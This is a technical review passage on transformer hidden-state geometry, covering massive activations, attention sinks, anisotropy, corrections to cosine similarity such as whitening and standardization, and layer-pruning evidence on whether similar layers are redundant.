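Larger models contain more extreme outliers, but only at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a hidden-state value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence gives roughly 40,000 values in each layer of that model, and at most four are massive. They are always in the same two coordinates (1415 and 2533), at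 the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In some other models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them.

Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onward, most attention goes to the two tokens that carry the massive activations. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes sinks as a way around this. The first token passes on almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so a head that puts its weight there has almost no effect.

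A massive activation affects similarity scores differently from a coordinate that is large everywhere. If one token in every 128 has a massive activation, only about one random pair in 16,000 joins two such tokens, which is too few for their near-perfect similarity to raise the average cosine noticeably. GPT-2's average cosine is 0.62 excluding first-position tokens, which confirms that the background similarity there comes from ordinary tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates that are large at many tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

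In GPT-2, the two phenomena are harder to separate. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that the coordinates studied by Timkey and van Schijndel reach values of up to 3,000 in the second-to-last layer. A coordinate that equals 3,000 at one token in 128 and zero everywhere else has a standard deviation of about 264. It could easily have the highest variance in the layer even though it doesn't distinguish the other 127 tokens from one another. Including or excluding first tokens can therefore change the results a great deal.

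Length makes the problem worse for measures that, unlike cosine, don't scale every vector to the same length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define anisotropy as the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single best direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the combined squared length of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Choosing that direction already captures M + αR, so the anisotropy is at least

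(M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose 100 tokens have vectors that are all perpendicular to one another, and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. The average cosine between different tokens is 0, but the one long vector raises this anisotropy to at least 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

Real models come close to this. In the middle layers of models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the first token's vector becomes enormously long, and the matrix of hidden states looks compressed into one direction. An entropy score measures this compression, with lower values meaning more compression. In LLaMA3-8B, it normally falls to 0.02 bits in the middle layers. When researchers removed what the first layer's feedforward network adds to the first token, the score stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits and the attention sinks disappeared.

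Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models compress information in their middle layers. Their intervention is good evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy, but weaker evidence that the representations of ordinary words become simpler, because they also found that the other tokens' alignment with the first token contributes little. Measuring the same layers without the first token would separate these two claims.

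### What do massive activations do?

The model needs these values to be large, but they act as constants and don't record anything about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) became infinite, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the values to their averages over other texts, performance hardly changed.

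*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that this dependence varies between models. Zeroing the activations was catastrophic in several LLaMA models and in Mistral-7B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5 to 26 million. In Phi-4 it rose only from 6.08 to 6.23, and in Falcon-2-11B from 4.91 to 5.28. Replacing the values with their averages did little harm in any of the models that had them, so the finding that they are constants generalizes well.

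Massive activations are best understood in Llama 2 7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector toward a particular trigger direction. An early feedforward block then amplifies the vector's component in that direction roughly quadratically and writes the result into a few coordinates. These large values stay in the residual stream until a late block adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. More than 99% of the tokens in the vocabulary develop massive activations when placed first, so position matters far more than the choice of token. After the early block, the affected tokens' vectors have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

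*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the activations to one layer and finds that they keep a stable direction afterward. How the amplification works is less settled. The quadratic account assumes that the feedforward block's gating function passes its inputs through almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this holds for only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the block's input acts as the switch instead.

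The intervention in LLaMA3-8B suggests that massive activations cause attention sinks, but training experiments show that sinks can exist without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46% to 45% and perplexity fell slightly. Training only on predictions with long contexts produced activations of up to 38,470 but a sink measure of 13%. A trained model can therefore rely on massive activations to form its sinks, even though a model trained differently would form them another way. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that both the activations and the sinks limit how much attention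 mixes the tokens' information.

### Do the 2021 findings hold for larger models?

How much a few coordinates dominate the similarity score depends on the model. Parupudi measured the share of variance in the largest coordinate for 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using one vector per sentence. It was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3% in Mistral-7B and 0.5% in a multilingual BERT. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten strongest directions raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the datasets' similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the strongest directions slightly lowered the correlation, because those directions carried useful information.

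The claim that later layers are affected most is doubtful for newer models, but the evidence here is not a layer-by-layer repeat of the 2021 analysis. In those models, massive activations appear in the middle layers and mostly disappear before the end. The average cosines that Holmström and colleagues measured mostly follow the same pattern, although massive activations at a few tokens can't explain that on their own.

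Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 texts. They found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of rogue dimensions from one layer can't be reused for another.

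These coordinates also matter more to the models than the ones in GPT-2 and XLNet did. Zeroing them substantially reduced next-word accuracy in six of the eight models, for example from 43% to 34% in Pythia-12B and from 50% to 32% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In five of the six, the outliers consistently push predictions toward frequent words such as "the", and the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time and Macocco and colleagues zeroed the whole group. Even so, a coordinate that distorts cosine in a current model may still matter to its predictions.

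It is also less certain at this scale that late layers preserve meaning as well as middle layers do. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of larger models and found that accuracy on several question-answering and sentence-classification tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, then declined. A trained classifier can give a rogue dimension a small weight, so cosine's sensitivity to outliers doesn't readily explain the decline. But these tasks test more than word similarity, and a late layer could preserve word meanings while making other information harder to read out linearly.

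## Which corrections to cosine similarity work, and what does each discard?

A shared mean and a few high-variance coordinates distort cosine similarity in different ways, and most corrections deal properly with only one of them. Some corrections adjust the similarity score after it is computed, while others change the vectors beforehand.

Four made-up vectors are enough to show the differences:

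A = (24, 6, 6), B = (24, 4, 4), C = (16, 6, 6), D = (16, 4, 4)

Their mean is (20, 5, 5), and the three coordinates have standard deviations of 4, 1 and 1. The first coordinate acts as a rogue dimension.

| Correction | A and B | A and C | A and D | Most similar to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw cosine) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 1.000 | D |
| Subtracting the average score | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.011 | D |
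| Centering | 0.78 | −0.78 | −1 | B |
| Standardization | −0.33 | 0.33 | −1 | C |
| Removing the top component | −1 | 1 | −1 | C |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 | B and C tie |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tie |

A is 1.5 times D, so their raw cosine is 1, but relative to the mean they are opposites. Centering makes B the most similar to A, because both are high in the large first coordinate. Standardization gives that coordinate the same weight as the others, which makes C the most similar to A because it matches A in two of the three coordinates.

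We can't tell from the numbers alone which row is right. If the first coordinate only separates full stops from other tokens, B's similarity to A is an artifact. If it encodes something the researcher wants to study, standardization has reduced its contribution to the similarity score.

### Subtracting from the score

The correction that Ethayarajh used is

adjusted score = cos(u, v) − b

where b is the layer's anisotropy. (In the example, the six pairs average 0.989.) Since b is the same for every pair in the layer, a pair that scored higher than another before the subtraction still does afterward. Nearest neighbors stay the same, and so does any correlation between the scores and human ratings. The subtraction can only matter when scores come from layers or models with different baselines.

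Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found that it does not affect even some comparisons between models. The study covers twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base version and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Jeong fed them short passages describing 21 emotional states, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the mean of the 21 averages from each one. Jeong then computed the 210 pairwise cosines for each model and compared two models by correlating their lists of cosines.

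The instruction-trained models from five of the families correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-trained version. It also had the highest anisotropy, at 0.997. The instruction-trained Mistral 7B had the lowest, at 0.491.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a baseline a from each model's scores and divide by their spread c:

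s′ = (s − a) / c, with c > 0

Jeong points out that this rescaling can't change the result. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. For Pearson correlation, dividing two lists by c₁ and c₂ also divides both their covariance and the product of their standard deviations by c₁c₂, so the factors cancel.

The proof is correct, but it only covers linear changes made to each model's scores separately. Jeong lists three kinds of correction it does not cover: nonlinear changes to the scores, changes to the vectors before computing cosines, and transformations that treat both models jointly. The first exception only matters for nonlinear changes that alter the order of the scores, because those that preserve the order also leave Spearman correlation unchanged.

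Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy next to the raw correlations and treating models with anisotropy above roughly 0.95 as unreliable. However, Jeong doesn't establish that anisotropy caused Gemma's low correlations. Jeong measured anisotropy on uncentered hidden states from twenty neutral sentences, but the emotion vectors were already centered, which should have removed most of the shared direction. Gemma's instruction-trained version still has an anisotropy of 0.982, yet it correlates with the other families at 0.53 to 0.63.

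A few dominant directions in the centered vectors seem a more likely cause. The base model's emotion cosines have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with less than 0.13 in the five other families, and cosines vary more when vectors are concentrated in fewer directions. Rounding error could also be the cause, because Jeong ran the models with 16-bit numbers and subtracting nearly identical vectors magnifies rounding errors. Removing the dominant directions would test the first explanation, but Jeong left that for later work.

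### Centering and standardizing

Centering replaces each vector x with x − μ, where μ is the layer's mean vector. It removes the shared direction but doesn't change the variance of any coordinate or the Euclidean distance between any two vectors. It therefore can't fix a rogue dimension whose variance is the problem, as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

The result also depends on which tokens are included in the mean. A massive activation might make one coordinate equal 3,000 at one token in 128 and zero at all the others. The mean of that coordinate is about 23, so centering changes its value at the other 127 tokens from zero to about −23, which creates a shared direction instead of removing one.

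Centering a small sample can also make cosines negative, because centered vectors add up to zero and so some must point away from others. If n centered vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1), which would be −0.05 for Jeong's 21 emotions. A slightly negative cosine between two emotions is therefore not evidence that the model represents them as opposites.

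Standardization also divides by each coordinate's standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance prevents any single coordinate from dominating because of its scale. It also discards the relative size of the coordinates, so a coordinate that hardly varies gets the same weight as one the model uses heavily.

Standardization also treats each coordinate separately, so it does not remove correlations between coordinates. Suppose that each of 768 coordinates is the sum of one common signal and its own independent noise, all with variance 1. Each coordinate then has a variance of 2, and standardization just divides them all by √2. Before the correction, the direction in which all coordinates rise together has a variance of 769, while every other direction has a variance of 1. That one direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in dot products,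 both before and after the correction. Standardization works on the rogue dimensions of the 2021 studies because they line up with individual coordinates.

### Removing the strongest directions

Principal component analysis finds dominant directions even when they don't line up with coordinates. The first principal component is the direction in which the centered vectors vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed centering the vectors and then deleting the first D components u₁, …, u_D:

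x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ

All-but-the-Top was developed for older models that give each word one fixed vector. In these models, the length of the shared mean was about one-sixth to one-half of the average length of the word vectors, and the top two components largely encoded word frequency. Removing two or three of the 300 components improved the match with human similarity ratings by 2.3% on average, but on the RG65 dataset the correlation for GloVe vectors fell from 0.770 to 0.744.

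Their printed algorithm differs from the formula above in one detail, multiplying uᵢ by x rather than x − μ. This puts the part of the mean that lies along the deleted directions back into every vector, with its sign reversed. In the example, the top component is the first coordinate, so all four vectors would end up with −20 there, and the cosine between A and B would be 0.99 again. The effect is smaller for word vectors with a short mean, but the mean can make up most of a contextual vector's length. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) prints the same version for contextual vectors. Anyone using the method on hidden states should check that the code projects the centered vectors.

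The other difficulty is choosing D, the number of components to remove. Mu and Viswanath suggest about one per hundred dimensions, which means 7 for GPT-2 and 41 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed 7, similarity scores in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no choice of D helped significantly for GPT-2.

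Unlike standardization, this method deletes directions completely, along with any meaning they carry. Parupudi notes this limitation of experiments that remove directions to test whether they cause a problem. Cosine may work better without the directions even if they contained more than noise. For example, the outliers in larger models that push predictions toward frequent words interfere with measuring word similarity, but they are also part of how the model predicts.

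### Whitening

Whitening equalizes the variance of all directions instead of deleting the largest. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the layer's vectors, it computes

z = W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Many matrices W meet this condition. Ono and colleagues chose the ZCA matrix, W = Σ^(−1/2), because it changes the vectors least. The choice doesn't affect cosine similarity, because the dot product of two whitened vectors is (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ), which contains Σ but not W.

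In the worked example, the second and third coordinates are always equal. Standardization counts them twice, which gives C its advantage over B. Whitening counts them once, so B and C tie.

The usual objection to whitening is that it amplifies noise. Whitening shrinks a direction with a variance of 100 by a factor of 10 and stretches one with a variance of 0.0001 by a factor of 100, even if that direction contains only rounding error. Ono and colleagues limit this by adding 0.001 to every variance, so no direction grows by more than a factor of about 32. They didn't test how much their results depend on that choice.

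Whitening also needs many samples. In the extreme case, when the number of vectors n is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening them with their own covariance matrix gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1), and erases all information about which vectors were close. For instance, it turns any triangle into an equilateral one.

The strongest evidence against whitening comes from *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models, using seven datasets, and whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 cases. BERT's average fell from 79.5% to 76.3%, and LLaMA's fell from 81.5% to 66.2%. On the CR dataset, LLaMA fell from 90.4% to 60.8%. CR has 3,777 sentences, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA's vectors, and the published algorithm estimates the covariance from the same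 vectors that it whitens. By the argument above, whitening should have made all the CR sentences about equally similar, which may explain part of the evidence against it.

BERT also lost two percentage points on a dataset with 10,664 sentences for its 768 dimensions, so too few samples can't be the whole explanation. Whitening is reversible when no direction has zero variance, so it loses no information, and a linear classifier with adjusted weights would make the same predictions as before. But those weights are harder to learn from limited data when noisy directions have as much variance as informative ones.

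Whitening does better when the task is to rank sentence pairs by similarity. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening raised BERT's average score on seven benchmarks from 63.0 to 67.8, although the score on one of them, SICK, fell from 63.8 to 60.4. Forooghi and colleagues confirmed the gain for BERT and found one for LLaMA, but whitening made OpenAI's embeddings worse. They conclude that it generally doesn't work for models already fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors.

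### Ranks instead of values

Rank correlation replaces the values in each vector with their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest, and correlates the ranks:

ρ(u, v) = cos(r(u) − r̄, r(v) − r̄)

Here r(u) is the vector of ranks, and r̄ = (d + 1)/2 is their average, which is subtracted from every entry. If the largest coordinate is 3,000, it counts no more than if it were only slightly larger than the next. This method needs no mean or covariance estimated from a sample of text, so it avoids the sampling problems of the other methods.

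Rank correlation discards the size of the differences between coordinates, and it removes a shared direction only if that direction is confined to a few coordinates. In the worked example, the coordinates of all four vectors rank in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1. The same problem occurs when hidden states share a mean that is spread over hundreds of coordinates, because the mean largely determines the order.

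Parupudi found that rank correlation beat cosine by an average of 0.053 on the nine models with the most concentrated variance. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, rank correlation improved the match with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardization or component removal. Standardization was the most reliable correction, and only the early layers of BERT showed no consistent gain from it. It is a good default for layers with rogue dimensions, but that comparison covered only models with 768 dimensions.

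### Which bias findings change after whitening?

The Word Embedding Association Test uses cosines to look for social biases in a model's vectors. One version tests whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. For each name w, it computes

s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. Subtracting a constant from every cosine doesn't change s, and multiplying every cosine by a positive constant doesn't change the effect size. As in Jeong's proof, a linear correction of the scores can't change the outcome, so a useful correction has to change the vectors.

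Ono and colleagues applied whitening to ten such tests on seven models, estimating each model's covariance from up to 100,000 text samples. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being statistically significant, 10 became significant, and significance did not change for the other 48.

| Type of association | Results | No longer significant | Newly significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects, instruments, weapons | 14 | 1 | 4 |
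| Race | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Gender | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Mental and physical disease | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Age | 7 | 0 | 1 |

After whitening, all three race tests lost significance in BERT and two did in GPT-2, but all three remained significant in RoBERTa. In GloVe, the effect size on one race test fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Other associations appeared only after whitening. In raw GPT-2 vectors, musical instruments were less associated with pleasantness than weapons were, with an effect size of −0.87. Whitening changed the effect size to +1.05. GPT-2's association of mathematics and science with men also changed from negative to positive.

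For GPT-2, there is independent evidence that the whitened result is more accurate, because whitening raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on one word benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. For word2vec, whose vectors were nearly isotropic from the start, whitening changed three of ten bias results but slightly lowered scores on two of the three similarity benchmarks, so there is no strong reason to prefer the whitened results. A result can also cross the significance threshold even when the change itself is not statistically significant.

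Ono and colleagues don't know why the losses are concentrated in the race tests. Word frequency might be part of the reason. If the top directions encode frequency, as Mu and Viswanath found in older models, and one group of names is rarer in the training text, then raw cosines could partly reflect rarity. Repeating the tests with names matched for frequency would help check this. Ono and colleagues warn against reading the lost results as evidence that models are less biased than people thought, and recommend reporting both versions.

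### Is anisotropy harmful?

Anisotropy can make cosine misleading without making the model worse, and it might even be useful. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that evenly spread vectors can't also form well-separated clusters. Clusters suit a linear classifier, because the best arrangement for it puts all examples of a class at the same point.

To check this, they trained linear classifiers for four tasks and let the training adjust the vectors too. During training, the vectors became more clustered and less isotropic, with correlations between the two measures from −0.81 to −0.98. They didn't test performance on new data, so the result shows how classifier training changes the vectors, but not that isotropy lowers accuracy.

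Embeddings can be isotropic and still form well-separated clusters. For example, three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle are perfectly separated and have the same variance in every direction of the plane. But k tight clusters can span at most k − 1 directions, so 2 classes that form tight clusters in 768 dimensions can't be isotropic.

Their argument makes sense of results that otherwise look contradictory. Spreading embeddings evenly tends to help with search and with ranking pairs by similarity, which need fine gradations, but it often hurts when the goal is to separate groups. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also concludes that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task.

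Uneven geometry doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of a bad language model. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, measuring its average cosine, its isotropy and its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. The best models often had a high effective rank, but none of the measures reliably predicted performance, whether applied to the unembedding matrix or to final-layer hidden states. Effective rank depended strongly on batch size and on weight decay, which keeps weights small.

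Earlier work blamed a collapse in effective rank for the worsening predictions of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of the same size with nearly the same design, and neither problem appeared. When they used less data and smaller batches, the effective rank fell substantially but the predictions didn't get worse. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline, at least in models this small. The largest of the 108 models had 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

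## Does high similarity between neighbouring layers mean that a layer does little?

A layer's output contains its input, so the two point in similar directions even when the layer adds something new and important. The corrections in the previous section don't remove this similarity, because much of it comes from the token's own vector, not from anything tokens share.

### The cosine of a residual update

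A layer turns the hidden state h into h′ = h + F(h). If the update F(h) is perpendicular to h and r times as long, the dot product of h and h′ is |h|², and h′ has length |h|√(1 + r²). This gives

cos(h, h′) = 1/√(1 + r²)

An update a tenth as long as the state leaves a cosine of 0.995, one half as long leaves 0.89, and even one as long as the state leaves 0.71. The 95% threshold for calling a layer "idle", mentioned in the first section, allows updates up to a third as long as the state.

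A direction that all tokens share raises the score further. Suppose h has a shared offset of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 3 that varies between tokens. If a layer replaces the varying part with one of the same length, perpendicular to both the old part and the offset, the cosine is still 100/109, or 0.92, although everything that distinguished the tokens has changed. Centering both layers first would give 0. A rogue dimension that stays nearly constant from layer to layer can have the same effect as the offset.

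Similarity also increases with depth before a model has learned anything. In an untrained pre-norm model, all layers add vectors of roughly the same length, while the residual stream keeps growing. If the updates were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the stream after L updates and after L + 1 would be √(L/(L + 1)), which is 0.71 for L = 1 and 0.98 for L = 30. *ShortGPT* derives this trend and takes it as a reason to expect redundant deep layers. It could just as well serve as a null baseline, since the architecture alone produces high cosines in deep layers. Training could offset the trend by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay discourages this, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

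### What happens when similar layers are gone?

Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs it, which cosine similarity alone can't show. *ShortGPT* ranks layers by Block Influence (one minus the cosine similarity) and deletes those with the lowest scores, without retraining. It deleted 9 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and 10 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. On average over 13 benchmarks, the two models kept 86% and 92% of their original performance, but the results differed greatly between tasks.

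| Task | Llama-2-7B, before and after | Llama-2-13B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 45.4 → 44.0 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.6 → 74.7 | 82.4 → 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 66.6 |
| CHID (filling in Chinese idioms) | 41.7 → 24.7 | 47.4 → 36.6 |
| XSum (writing a one-sentence summary) | 19.4 → 0.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
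| CMNLI (three-way classification) | 33.0 → 33.0 | 33.0 → 33.0 |

The averages are also somewhat flattering. The intact models were already at chance on CMNLI, so they had nothing to lose there.

The contrast between perplexity and MMLU accuracy is sharpest in a version of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at lower precision. Deleting 9 layers made the model much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, but its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed at 43%.

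The last layer doesn't fit the pattern of redundant deep layers. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, and deleting only its feedforward network raised perplexity nearly as much. *ShortGPT* suggests that this network effectively belongs to the output stage that scores the vocabulary.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers. They converted the cosine between a block's input and output into an angle, using just the last token, which is the only one that can draw on the whole text. For each block size, they deleted the block with the smallest angle and then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning.

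Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had deleted 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B or 20% in Qwen models, then dropped abruptly to chance. After healing, however, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily as they deleted more layers. In Llama-2-70B, any deletion also lowered scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They concluded that deep layers probably matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

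They also tried ignoring similarity and deleting the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, this was much worse than choosing layers by angle, so the cosine did help find layers that could be removed with less harm. After healing, the two strategies performed almost equally well.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that healing can make random deletion competitive when only 25% of the layers are deleted. A good score after healing is therefore weak evidence that the deleted layers did little. When 50% were deleted, the choice of layers mattered. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models scored 21 when layers were chosen at random, 31 when they were chosen by cosine similarity, and 42 when they were chosen by how much accuracy fell without them.

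### Where cosine and deletion disagree

Cosine similarity and layer deletion mostly give similar results at the ends of the network. Hinostroza and colleagues compared them on the middle layers, deleting one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measuring the effect on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognize as important. Among the remaining 28, layers that changed their input more tended to matter more, but the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

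OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest counterexample. Its input and output are very similar, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% and reduced performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, to chance.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Getting the exact rank right among 28 layers is a strict test, since a random ordering would be wrong 96.4% of the time, but cosine did only slightly better than that.

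A layer with a tiny update can matter this much if later layers amplify what it adds. An update one-hundredth as long as the state leaves a cosine of 0.99995 between the layer's input and output, but the final prediction can depend on it entirely. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs and any ε > 0, some transformer answers everything correctly but gets every answer wrong without its most similar layer, which has a Block Influence of ε. The proof constructs a special model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models, for which OLMo's layer 16 is better evidence.

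Deleting layers also reveals differences between tasks that cosine similarity mostly misses. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a math dataset but only about 1% on a coding dataset. Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment by Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, but chose which layers to delete by their effect on accuracy on each task's training set. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they deleted 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy barely fell after they deleted two layers. Reasoning tasks had therefore appeared to need every layer partly because the layers to delete were chosen by cosine similarity.

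A choice of which layers to prune that is tuned to one task may not suit other tasks. Models pruned for accuracy on general web text averaged 50% over eight benchmarks, compared with about 60% for models pruned using cosine similarity.

Multiple-choice tests make layers look more dispensable than they are. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, chosen by Block Influence, and fine-tuned the model on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and even full fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems raised it only to 51.5%.

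*ShortGPT* speculates that errors accumulate over a long answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues checked only the first token of answers to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, and still found that deleting single layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looks at questions that a model could answer both freely and by choosing from a list. After pruning, models often could no longer answer freely but could still choose the correct answer from the list.

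"Redundant" can mean that a layer is safe to delete, but it can also mean that two layers can swap places, or that one layer's weights can be copied into the other's position. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested swapping and copying by measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each change. In Qwen3-8B, deleting one layer chosen using the swap test raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting one chosen using CKA raised it by 9.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap and copy tests worked equally well for choosing deletions, so the better guide depends on the model.

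### Are transformer layers nearly linear?

A different score seems to show that layers do very little beyond what a single matrix could do. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected a layer's input vectors X and output vectors Y, centered both and scaled each collection to a total squared length of 1. They then looked for the matrix A that best turns the inputs into the outputs:

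linearity = 1 − min |XA − Y|², over all matrices A

"Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear" measures how well a linear map predicts a layer's outputs from its inputs. The scores were close to 1 in all the models tested, with a headline value of 0.99. Linearity fell considerably when the map had to predict only the updates, meaning the outputs minus the inputs. The paper attributes the high scores partly to the updates being short.

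The size of this effect follows from the definition. A linear map can copy the input perfectly, so all of the error comes from the update. If s is the linearity of the update alone, and |F|² and |Y|² are the total squared lengths of the centered updates and outputs before scaling, then

linearity = 1 − (1 − s) · |F|²/|Y|²

Suppose the updates are a tenth as long as the inputs and no linear map can predict any part of them, so s = 0. The linearity is still 0.99. If the updates are half as long as the inputs, it is 0.8. A layer can therefore score 0.99 because it is nearly linear or because its updates are short, even if those updates are completely nonlinear.

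Centering removes the effect of a shared mean on this score, but directions with high variance still dominate it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only 8 principal components in a model with 768 coordinates preserved 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. A linear map could likewise explain 99% of the variance and miss something the model needs.

Replacing layers with linear maps is a more direct test. In Mistral 7B, the best linear map explained 93% of the variance for the last layer but only 17% for the first. Replacing the last layer alone raised perplexity by 1.71. After five replacements in sequence, perplexity had risen by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the other maps.

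*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) excludes the residual path by fitting a linear map to the feedforward network's output alone, then tests the map on new data. Testing on new data matters because a linear map can usually fit a sample perfectly if the sample has no more vectors than dimensions.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighboring layers toward 1. The updates became less linear, and the 650-million-parameter model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for the penalty with more nonlinear processing. If high similarity meant that a layer did little, we would expect this training to make the model worse.

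### Short updates in the second half

Csordás and colleagues measured updates directly in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. The length of the updates relative to the state was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose in the last few layers. After the earliest layers, the cosine between each update and the state it was added to was mostly negative in the first half and then turned positive. They interpret this change in sign as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them.

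The sign of c has a modest effect on the similarity between layers. For an update of any direction,

cos(h, h′) = (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²)

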